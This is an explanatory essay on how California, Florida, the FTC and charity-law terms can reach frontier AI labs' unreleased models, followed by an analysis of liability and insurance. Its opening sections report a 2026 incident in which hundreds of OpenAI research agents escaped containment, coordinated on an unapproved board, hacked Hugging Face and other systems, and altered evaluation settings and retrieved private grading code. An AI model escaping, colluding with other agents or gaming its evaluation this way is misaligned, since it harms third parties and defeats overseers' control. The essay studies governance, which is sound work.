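The Pentagon has leverage only over labs that want to sell to the government. In the autumn of 2026, other officials tried to reach unreleased models with laws that apply to almost any business, mostly consumer-protection and nuisance law. These officials have already extracted unpublished facts from OpenAI. In early December, it was still unclear whether a judge would order a developer to change how it trains or tests a model.

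### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though early accounts described one rogue agent. OpenAI was evaluating unreleased research models at the time. METR, the outside evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

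The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

Hugging Face bore most of the known harm. Its entire security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written summary of the complaint. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own systems. OpenAI says that on July 19, five of them ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. California says a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. It also lists attacks on databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases of health information.

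A typical data-security case looks quite different. In May 2026, California sued over a breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe, in which an outside hacker stole data on nearly 7 million of the company's customers, including 855,541 Californians (Willkie, 2026). In OpenAI's case, the company's own agents carried out the attack, the main victim was another business, and the models behind the attack weren't for sale.

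### Unfair competition without a customer

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. One of its two main claims rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law's definition doesn't mention a product or a customer, so a company's research can plausibly count as a business practice. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost money, although private plaintiffs have had to since California voters changed the law in 2004.

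California can win this claim by proving that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It doesn't have to prove all three.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. The UCL adds its own remedies for the violation, which helps when the other law has weak remedies or none. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but has no enforcement clause. The Institute for Law & AI expects any enforcement to go through the UCL.

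The obvious law to borrow for the attack on Hugging Face is the state's computer-crime statute, which punishes people who knowingly access a computer system without permission. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, and the law has no settled way of deciding whether software did something "knowingly". California would probably have to show that OpenAI's staff knew enough about what the agents were doing. Its complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The claim is much stronger if staff saw those signs and ignored them than if they missed them.

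Unfairness is harder to define, because California's courts have never agreed on a test for consumer cases. Some courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, some ask whether it goes against a policy set out in a particular statute, and others apply a test like the FTC's.

If the judge weighs harm against usefulness, OpenAI has a decent argument, because a developer has to find out whether a model can hack before deciding whether to release it. But California objects mainly to how OpenAI ran its experiments. According to the complaint, the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and it did so in a test environment with exploitable flaws.

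A test based on statutory policy might suit California better, since the state could cite both the computer-crime law and SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 already sets the rules for internal testing and that a judge shouldn't add to them, but this defense would probably fail. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), a dispute over cellphone sales, the California Supreme Court held that judges can't call a practice unfair if the legislature has specifically permitted it, but that failing to ban a practice isn't the same as permitting it.

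A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public. California says OpenAI assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on those assurances or that OpenAI meant to mislead.

OpenAI could argue that the statements weren't about anything it was selling. California's best answer is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that its statements were commercial speech, so the state's consumer laws could apply to them. Customers can't judge OpenAI's test environment by using ChatGPT, just as they can't judge a factory's working conditions by looking at the shoes.

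Fraud is probably the strongest part of the UCL claim, but winning on it might not make testing much safer. OpenAI could comply by promising less, as companies can in the FTC's deception cases. To make OpenAI test more carefully, California needs to win on unfairness or on its other main claim, public nuisance.

### Why not SB 53?

The complaint's heading cites the UCL and the state's nuisance law but not SB 53, which California wrote for this kind of company. A violation of SB 53 could still serve as the unlawful act behind the UCL claim, but the state has not brought a separate claim under SB 53.

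This was probably a sensible choice. State officials said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so it would have been hard to accuse OpenAI of illegally failing to report it. SB 53 provides for capped fines, while the UCL lets a judge order whatever is needed to prevent the practice. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but the UCL does not.

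If California wins by relying on older law, other developers will know more about the UCL but may learn almost nothing about what SB 53 requires of them. The California Attorney General's January 2025 advisory had warned them that older laws applied, but an engineer can't determine from a general warning how isolated a test environment has to be.

### Which public right?

To prove a public nuisance, California must show interference with a right shared by the public. Hugging Face's right to keep intruders out of its servers is private, and violating many people's private rights doesn't automatically create a public nuisance. California's complaint describes a danger to anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The public right would be something like safe use of the internet, much as older cases protected safe use of a road.

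Old cases about explosives may be California's best precedent for acting before a disaster. Judges have long treated storing explosives in the middle of a town as a public nuisance, even if nothing has blown up, because the danger alone affects everyone nearby. A model that is very good at hacking and is kept in a test environment it can escape is a reasonable comparison. The danger of explosives is well known, but for a model, a judge would need evidence of how likely another escape is and how much damage it could do.

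Modern nuisance suits have often been about products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld most of a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs after selling them.

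That reasoning helps a drug company more than it helps OpenAI. OpenAI had not released the models behind the attack and was responsible for containing them, so it is more like a factory whose smoke drifts over a town. Nuisance law may therefore reach a frontier model more easily before its release than after, when millions of users help decide what it does.

It may not do so quickly, however. The California lead-paint case began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019.

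### "The AI did it"

The complaint criticizes "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI systems. The idea of rogue AI might help a defendant, because if the agents acted on their own, perhaps nobody at the company is to blame.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies whether or not the developer has released the system.

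AB 316 leaves OpenAI most other defenses, including that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. Foreseeability will probably be the main dispute, and California has prepared for it by pointing out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it hard for OpenAI to claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. This gives developers an unfortunate reason to say less in public about risks, although internal documents can also show what they knew.

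AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits a lawsuit by Hugging Face better than one by the state. California would presumably answer that it is suing on behalf of the public and that the public was harmed.

### More than 80 losses of control

During the state's investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. The company had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time California sued, according to Hetzscholdt. If both figures count the same kind of incident, the state used an old investigative power to uncover more than 50 that the public didn't know about.

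The number alone doesn't indicate how dangerous the incidents were, because an agent that briefly visited a forbidden web page and one that took over a server might each count as one loss of control. It also doesn't indicate how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures in a thousand tests would suggest a much worse problem than eighty in ten million, though even the lower rate would be worrying if one failure could be catastrophic.

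California wants these details and says OpenAI has withheld them. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office and will keep sharing information (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

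The disagreement shows the main weakness of a subpoena, which is that a company legally required to answer can object and make the state take the time to enforce it in court. The lawsuit gives California another way to get the documents, because both sides can now demand evidence from each other under a judge's supervision. Even so, four months passed between the break-in and the suit, whereas a company testing a self-driving car has to report a serious crash to the federal government within days.

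OpenAI also says it has fixed much of what went wrong. It published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations its agents had affected. In August it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, according to Lecher (2026) in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*.

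These changes may be OpenAI's best argument against an injunction, since judges are often reluctant to order a company to stop what it has already stopped. California can reply that OpenAI had also promised strict controls before the attack.

### What California wants the court to do

According to Smalley, California wants an order to stop the unfair practices, repayment of money people lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant it proves responsible. Hetzscholdt adds that the state wants OpenAI to surrender profits. California also wants the court to abate the nuisance, which means removing whatever makes the company's testing dangerous.

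The repayment may not help Hugging Face much. Restitution under the UCL normally returns money that a defendant took from someone, and OpenAI took none from Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have to sue separately for the cost of two weeks of repairs.

An order about testing could matter far more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to let outside experts inspect its test environments, have staff watch dangerous experiments, or report each loss of control to the state. Precise requirements like these would be easier to enforce than an order to test "safely", which would be vague in the same way as the FTC's order against LabMD. But a judge would need a lot of expert help to write them, and might have to revise them whenever OpenAI changed how it trains its models.

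### Suing five developers at once

California's suit can bind only OpenAI. On November 12, four days before the state filed it, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Another nonprofit had already sued OpenAI on September 29 over the break-in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

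The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The other evidence includes an OpenAI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an Anthropic model that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

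Unlike the attorney general, these plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. Resources they diverted to dealing with AI may count as such a loss. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the UCL because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened its mission.

Getting the order the nonprofits want would be much harder. California says one company tested its models carelessly, whereas the nonprofits say nobody knows how to control these systems, so developing them is unfair however carefully a company does it. They may be right about the science, but a judge would have to halt the work of five of the world's most valuable businesses under a general law on business practices, and most would probably leave a decision that large to the legislature. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss,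 its main value may be that the plaintiffs can demand internal documents from all five companies.

### The FTC's inquiry

At the federal level, an FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating leading AI labs and METR over the potential dangers of their technology (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The investigation began before the Hugging Face break-in, so it is one of the few official actions against frontier developers that the incident could not have prompted.

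Including METR was unusual because it is a nonprofit that evaluates models and doesn't sell a chatbot, and the FTC generally can't bring cases against genuine nonprofits. The agency can still demand documents from anyone likely to have relevant ones. METR's documents could be useful evidence, since it has seen things inside labs that few other outsiders have. But labs often give evaluators access voluntarily, and may share less if they expect the information to reach a law-enforcement agency.

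By October 15, the FTC had sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, citing possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demands go further into frontier risk than the FTC's companion-chatbot study did, because they cover safety incidents in general.

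On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency didn't name them. It also said more organizations would receive demands for documents.

Anthropic was pitching its stock to investors that same day, and had told them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm another of the company's warnings, that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and the FTC's chairman also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. The investigation may still be justified, because Anthropic's models had caused incidents. But an outsider can't easily tell a serious safety inquiry from pressure on a company the administration dislikes, and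 the FTC lost much of its independence when the Supreme Court let the president fire commissioners at will.

### Who is the injured consumer?

The FTC can ask about almost anything that might reveal a violation. To win a case, though, it has to connect the problem to consumers, which is difficult if the company never sold the model.

A deception case would start with the developer's existing customers. ChatGPT subscribers haven't used OpenAI's research models, but they may have read the company's promises about safety. Those promises could matter a good deal to a hospital deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its records, but a student who uses ChatGPT for homework probably didn't choose it because of how OpenAI contains its experiments.

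Customers could also be the victims in an unfairness case. If AI agents with control of OpenAI's internal systems could reach users' conversations, the FTC could treat the incident as a data-security failure, much as it did when outsiders hacked Wyndham. This may be the safest theory because a court would have to accept very little that is new. It would do more to protect customers' data than to protect the public from the model, but a company has to control its agents to some extent to keep them away from that data.

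Courts have counted people who never dealt with a company among the victims of its unfair practices. Neovi ran a website where people could create checks without proving that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to take money from strangers, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Neovi had treated those strangers unfairly. The FTC could make a similar argument about people whose data or services an escaped agent damages. But Neovi's victims lost money from their bank accounts, while the best-documented loss at Hugging Face is its employees' time. The FTC would have to find consumers who suffered a real injury, or persuade a judge that another escape would probably injure some.

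None of these theories covers a dangerous model that stays inside the lab if it puts no customer's data at risk and the company makes no misleading claims about it. If a company honestly announced that it was training a model capable of designing a pathogen but kept the model under weak security, the FTC would have to argue that the model was likely to be stolen or escape and that consumers would be hurt as a result. A court might accept that argument, but the FTC has never won a case like it.

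### Florida asks for a halt

On September 28 Florida asked the court hearing its case against OpenAI to bar the company from developing models without guardrails from a third party. Such an order could take effect long before a trial, but courts usually grant one before trial only when the plaintiff is likely to win and waiting would cause serious harm.

The request doesn't fit very well with the lawsuit Florida filed in June, which was mostly about ChatGPT's behavior toward its users and what OpenAI had told them. The Florida Attorney General's Office says it can enforce the state's consumer-protection act and common law in the public interest. But the act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines with words like advertising, offering and providing, and OpenAI does none of these things when it trains a model that nobody can buy yet. Florida could answer that OpenAI trains its models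 to sell them. It could also rely on its negligence and nuisance claims, which don't require a sale.

Another difficulty is that Florida wants one of its judges to control research on the other side of the country, while California is trying to regulate research at a company based in San Francisco. A Florida court can order a company to stop harming Floridians, and an escaped agent could harm them from anywhere. But if every state could halt development until labs met its conditions, labs would have to satisfy the strictest judge in the country, as supporters of a single federal rule fear. The Florida court would also have to decide who may serve as the third party and what counts as a guardrail.

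### The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

California and Delaware already had some control over OpenAI's unreleased models because the company, unusually, began as a nonprofit. A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this duty because the public it is meant to benefit usually can't sue. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its business in 2025, it needed the two states not to object, so they could bargain with it.

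Under the terms they obtained that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity, not its shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require the company to reduce a model's risks or stop the model's release. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is binding and includes the committee's review of each model's safety and security.

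This arrangement comes closer than almost any other in the United States to requiring approval before release, but the decision belongs to OpenAI's own committee rather than the state. An attorney general could complain if the committee stopped meeting or the company ignored it, but would find it harder to challenge the committee for reviewing a model and wrongly judging it safe.

The committee's power to stop a release may also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on research models, which can escape before anyone proposes to release them. To prevent such escapes, the committee would have to review dangerous experiments as well as finished products, and OpenAI might dispute whether the terms require those reviews.

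These terms cover only OpenAI. Google, Meta and Anthropic didn't start as charities, so they never needed an attorney general's permission to become ordinary businesses. The states had the most leverage over OpenAI before they approved its restructuring, and they can now enforce only the written terms. Bonta's November complaint names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant but doesn't cite charity law in its heading. He may think the terms don't cover the break-in, or he may be saving a charity-law claim for later.

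### The powers compared

| Power | Hook | What it can reveal | What it could stop | Untested legal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law, used by the state | Any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Internal incidents, through subpoenas and then the lawsuit | Careless testing and misleading claims about it | Whether testing a model that nobody can buy is an unfair practice |
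| The same law, used by nonprofits | The same, if the plaintiffs lost money or property | Documents from five developers, if the case survives | Further development, if a judge goes that far | Whether developing frontier models is unfair in itself |
| Public nuisance | A danger to a right that the public shares | The same evidence as in the state's suit | Whatever makes the testing dangerous | Whether safe use of the internet is such a right |
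| FTC Act, Section 5 | Deception, or likely injury to consumers | Documents and testimony from labs and evaluators | Deceptive claims and practices that endanger consumers | Who the injured consumer is |
| Florida's consumer and injury law | ChatGPT's alleged harm to Floridians | Evidence that OpenAI must produce in the case | Development without outside guardrails | Whether a Florida judge can halt research in California |
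| Charity-law terms | OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit | How OpenAI's safety committee reviews models | The release of an unsafe OpenAI model | Whether the terms cover experiments as well as releases |

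## Can penalties after the fact prevent a catastrophe?

California and Florida are seeking money from OpenAI as well as court orders against it. The threat of having to pay works fairly well at preventing many ordinary accidents, but it works badly when the harm would be far larger than anything the company could pay, as it would be in the worst disasters involving frontier models.

### When to sue and when to regulate

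The standard way to choose between lawsuits and safety rules comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Shavell thought the choice depended on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

With deepfakes, it matters little who knows more about the risk. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate knows whom it will hurt, and so do the legislators who ban it. With chatbot deaths, the company knows much more than any regulator about how people use its product, so it makes sense to let the company find the best precautions and penalize it when they fail. Developers also know more than officials about what their models can do, but that may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't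 take precautions against something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

A teenager who makes a deepfake usually can't pay much, though the company that supplied the tool often can. A large developer can easily pay for a chatbot death. OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year in late November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate it takes in $20 million in less than four hours, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

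Many people who make deepfakes escape lawsuits because their victims can't identify them. When a death is linked to a chatbot, there is usually a transcript and the family has a reason to sue, although a confidential settlement can keep the facts from the public. If someone made a pathogen that caused a pandemic, investigators might never learn that an AI model had helped, let alone which one.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, treat escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay as separate problems. Larger awards help only with the first. If only half of the companies that injure people are sued, courts can double the damages to make up for the other half. But doubling the damages has no effect on a company that already couldn't pay the original amount.

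Lawsuits can cost less than regulation because, as Shavell (2012) pointed out, courts check whether a company was careful only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to check companies all the time. This saves little for deepfakes, because nobody could afford a separate lawsuit over each of several million images. Chatbot deaths are rare enough for courts to examine one at a time. For a catastrophe, waiting until people are hurt is too late, and the saving would be small anyway because there are only about five frontier labs to supervise.

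Shavell thought the law mostly got these choices right, leaving ordinary injuries to lawsuits and regulating serious dangers to health or the environment directly. By the same reasoning, lawsuits are a reasonable way to deal with chatbot deaths, deepfakes call for rules on the companies that supply the tools, and catastrophic risks need safety rules in advance.

### What $2,500 a violation adds up to

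Unlike damages, a fine doesn't have to match the harm, so a state could in theory punish near misses heavily enough to prevent a disaster. The California Attorney General's Office lists the maximum fine under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) as $2,500 per violation. But the law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total depends mostly on how the judge counts them.

OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, OpenAI would pay at most $200,000. If the judge decided that OpenAI's safety claims had misled a million users and counted one violation per user, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

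Judges have used very different numbers in earlier cases. *People v. Johnson & Johnson* concerned pelvic mesh, an implant that left some women in permanent pain. The trial judge counted every misleading set of instructions and every misleading marketing communication under both the UCL and the state's false-advertising law. The company wanted the judge to count days instead, or to use the rate at which patients needed another operation. The appeals court accepted the judge's method but removed the fines for sales conversations because nobody had proved what the salespeople said, which cut the total from $344 million to $302 million. The final count was 241,630 violations, or $1,250 each, according to *Brief Calls on SCOTUS to Review Near Limitless Per Violation Civil Penalties* from ATRA, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits.

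Ashford University, an online college, was penalized much less heavily for misleading prospective students. The judge found 1,243,099 violations but imposed only $22.4 million in penalties, or about $18 per violation, according to *Cal. appeals court affirms use of statistical sampling* (2024). The appeals court also let the state estimate the number of violations from a sample. California might therefore be able to estimate how many people OpenAI misled without questioning each of them.

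The table applies these rates to hypothetical counts for OpenAI. The last column shows how long the company takes to earn the same amount in revenue.

| What the judge counts | Penalty for each | Total | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 losses of control | $2,500 | $200,000 | 2 minutes |
| 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack | $2,500 | $1.75 million | 18 minutes |
| 1 million misled users | $18, as for Ashford | $18 million | 3 hours |
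| 1 million misled users | $1,250, as for Johnson & Johnson | $1.25 billion | 9 days |
| 1 million misled users | $2,500 | $2.5 billion | 18 days |

The totals could double, since California is seeking penalties from two OpenAI entities. The judge may also consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and how much money the defendant has. A rich company can therefore expect to pay closer to the maximum of $2,500 per violation, but not more.

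Even $2.5 billion is only 5% of a year's revenue at OpenAI's current rate, or 0.25% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. Paying that much would hurt, but a developer might prefer to risk it if it expected to lose its lead over rivals during a long delay.

These penalties also give OpenAI more reason to say less about safety than to test more carefully. Penalties for misleading users can add up to large totals, but the fine for losing control of a model is small. Even the $1 million maximum under SB 53 equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

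In the mesh case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that courts should count the consumers a company advertised to, not its communications. That rule might not give business groups what they want. It could be much worse for OpenAI, because a single blog post about safety can reach millions of people.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court might order it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were only $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

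In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *x* is the cost of precautions, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident after taking them, and *L* is the harm. If a company has to pay for any accident it causes but its assets *A* are smaller than *L*, it will minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead, ignoring the part of the harm it could not pay for.

Suppose a developer has $200 billion and its work creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but because the developer can't pay more than it has, its expected liability is only $200 million, or 2% of that. Now suppose it could halve the risk by spending $1 billion on better containment. The spending would be well worth it, because it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $100 million, so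 a developer that cared only about money wouldn't do it.

Limited assets can also lead a company to do too much of something dangerous. Shavell's example was an electric company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) similarly concluded that firms that can escape liability through bankruptcy are unlikely to choose the right scale of operation. For an AI developer, scale could mean how many risky experiments it runs at once.

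Negligence law reduces the problem, because a company that took enough care owes nothing. If the law required the $1 billion containment system, building it would remove the developer's expected liability of $200 million. Under strict liability, where being careful is no defense, the same system would save only $100 million. Negligence law doubles the incentive in this example, but the saving is still far less than the system would cost.

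This is a problem for advocates of strict liability for AI. Their best reply is that negligence law works only if a judge can say what level of care would have been enough, and nobody is sure yet how to contain a frontier model. Strict liability at least gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident happens. In the example above, the developer's expected liability is $9.8 billion less than the expected harm. Suppose the same work also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that costs $100 million. To close that gap, a court would have to add $98 billion in punitive damages if the small accident happened, because one-tenth of $98 billion is $9.8 billion. The developer would then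 expect to pay for the full risk, and the $1 billion containment system would be worth buying.

The developer could pay $98 billion, which is nearly half of what it has. But if the chance of a small accident were 1 in 50, the punitive damages would have to be $490 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The proposal therefore works best when small accidents are fairly common and the chance of a catastrophe is low.

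The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert said 1 in 1,000 and another said 1 in 100,000, the award would differ by a factor of 100 depending on which one the court believed. Courts would have some evidence, such as internal test results and warnings from employees. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". But a jury would struggle to turn such evidence into a probability it could use to calculate damages.

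The Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much larger than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The $98 billion award would be 980 times the compensation. A statute might help by telling companies in advance how courts will calculate the damages, but it can't override the constitutional limit.

A subtler objection is that developers might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a company could block its agents from the websites whose owners are most likely to complain, while leaving the agents just as able to escape. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that this was a real problem and answered that the punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. Damages should be high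 if the precautions that prevent one would also prevent the other, and low if the small harm has little to do with catastrophe.

This is a good answer if courts can measure the link, but that might take years of research into how models fail.

Weil says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or think the plan is politically hopeless, and that fewer people dispute its merits once they accept the risk. The political objection is serious because a legislature willing to expose developers to $98 billion awards would probably be willing to pass safety rules too.

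### Would insurers keep labs careful?

Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the developer in the example, the share would be 98%. Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen a company's incentive to be careful if insurers can see how careful it is, and to weaken that incentive if they can't. A company that pays the same premium however careful it is has less reason to take care once the insurer covers its losses.

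Insurers could check whether a frontier lab logs what its agents do, who can switch off the monitoring, and whether outsiders have tried to break out of its test environments. They would find it much harder to tell whether engineers take warnings seriously, or whether a model behaves well only when someone is watching. Shavell similarly wrote in a 1986 paper that insurers can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device, but not always how well it has trained the people who operate a nuclear plant.

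Insurers can also run out of money, as Anthropic has warned its investors. A rule requiring $10 trillion of coverage would in effect ban development, because no insurer could sell the policy. A requirement of, say, $20 billion might still be useful, because an insurer with that much to lose would have a reason to inspect the lab before agreeing to cover it.

### What a lawsuit can do before a disaster

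Penalties may be the least useful part of enforcement for catastrophic risk. An investigation can reveal information while there is still time to act on it. Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and by November 16 the state could tell the public about the 80-plus losses of control. That probably did more for safety than a $200,000 fine would, because legislators and other labs' customers now know what to ask about.

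A court order also avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a company can follow safety rules even when the harm they prevent is larger than it could pay for. But judges don't always grant one, even after finding serious misconduct. In the mesh case, the trial judge fined Johnson & Johnson hundreds of millions of dollars but refused an injunction. According to ATRA, more than 70 doctors had praised the products in a letter, and the judge worried an injunction might lead the company to withdraw them from California. A frontier developer could collect similar letters from hospitals and security teams that rely on its models. California would have a better chance of getting an order that covered only how OpenAI tests its models, because customers could keep using the models already for sale.

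Bad publicity might cost a developer more than a fine, but there is little sign of that yet. OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as at the end of September, although nine states had sued the company in between. EconoTimes reported that the company was nearly 20% below its own quarterly projections, but competition could explain the shortfall just as well as the lawsuits.

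Investors can also press a company to be careful, and lawsuits give them a reason to ask questions. Shareholders notice things like the money SpaceX has set aside for claims such as those over Grok's images. But they can't lose more than they invested. If a catastrophe would wipe out the company, its investors, much like the company itself, have no financial reason to care whether it costs the world $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

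### Did liability make other industries safer?

Anesthesia is one of the better examples of malpractice claims leading to safer practice. In the early 1980s, American anesthesiologists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. In 1985 their professional society began studying old claims and found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen. Hospitals adopted standards for monitoring patients' breathing and oxygen levels, and both deaths and premiums fell. The claims helped doctors see what was going wrong, though better technology and doctors' wish to protect their patients also contributed to the improvement.

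That worked because there were many similar accidents, each small enough for an insurer to pay for, and a fairly cheap device could prevent a lot of them. Chatbot deaths have some of these features, but catastrophes have none.

Liability did much less to make pelvic mesh safer. One court found that Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon knew about serious risks of one device before launching it in 2005 and failed to disclose them fully. Another upheld punitive damages partly because every version of a different device's instructions from 2000 to 2015 had understated its dangers. Patients won awards of $12.5 million, $13.5 million and $20 million in separate cases. California's $302 million penalty became final after the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*. These awards and penalties came after women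 had been living with the implants for years. We can't tell from this case how often liability works, though, because companies that warn people properly don't end up in these lawsuits.

Nuclear power is the closest comparison for a catastrophe. Japan makes the operators of nuclear plants strictly liable for accidents, with no upper limit. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco) estimated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could hit its Fukushima plant, which could withstand less than half that. Despite the warning and its unlimited liability, the company ordered more study and put off building defenses. After the tsunami of 2011 caused three meltdowns, Tepco couldn't pay the claims and the government had to rescue it.

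The United States has never relied on liability alone for nuclear safety. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited what operators owe after an accident and required them to carry insurance. If one plant's insurance runs out, every operator must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the money available for compensation to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about the others' mistakes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up their own inspection body, and insurers consider its ratings when setting premiums. A similar fund for frontier labs could give each lab a reason to ask how its rivals test their models.

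But a nuclear plant also needs a federal license and has government inspectors on site, whatever its insurer thinks. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either one. Regulators make mistakes because they don't know enough about the risks, and liability is too weak because some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. For frontier models, using both would mean setting minimum safeguards by law and keeping the threat of lawsuits for developers that know about a danger the rules have missed.
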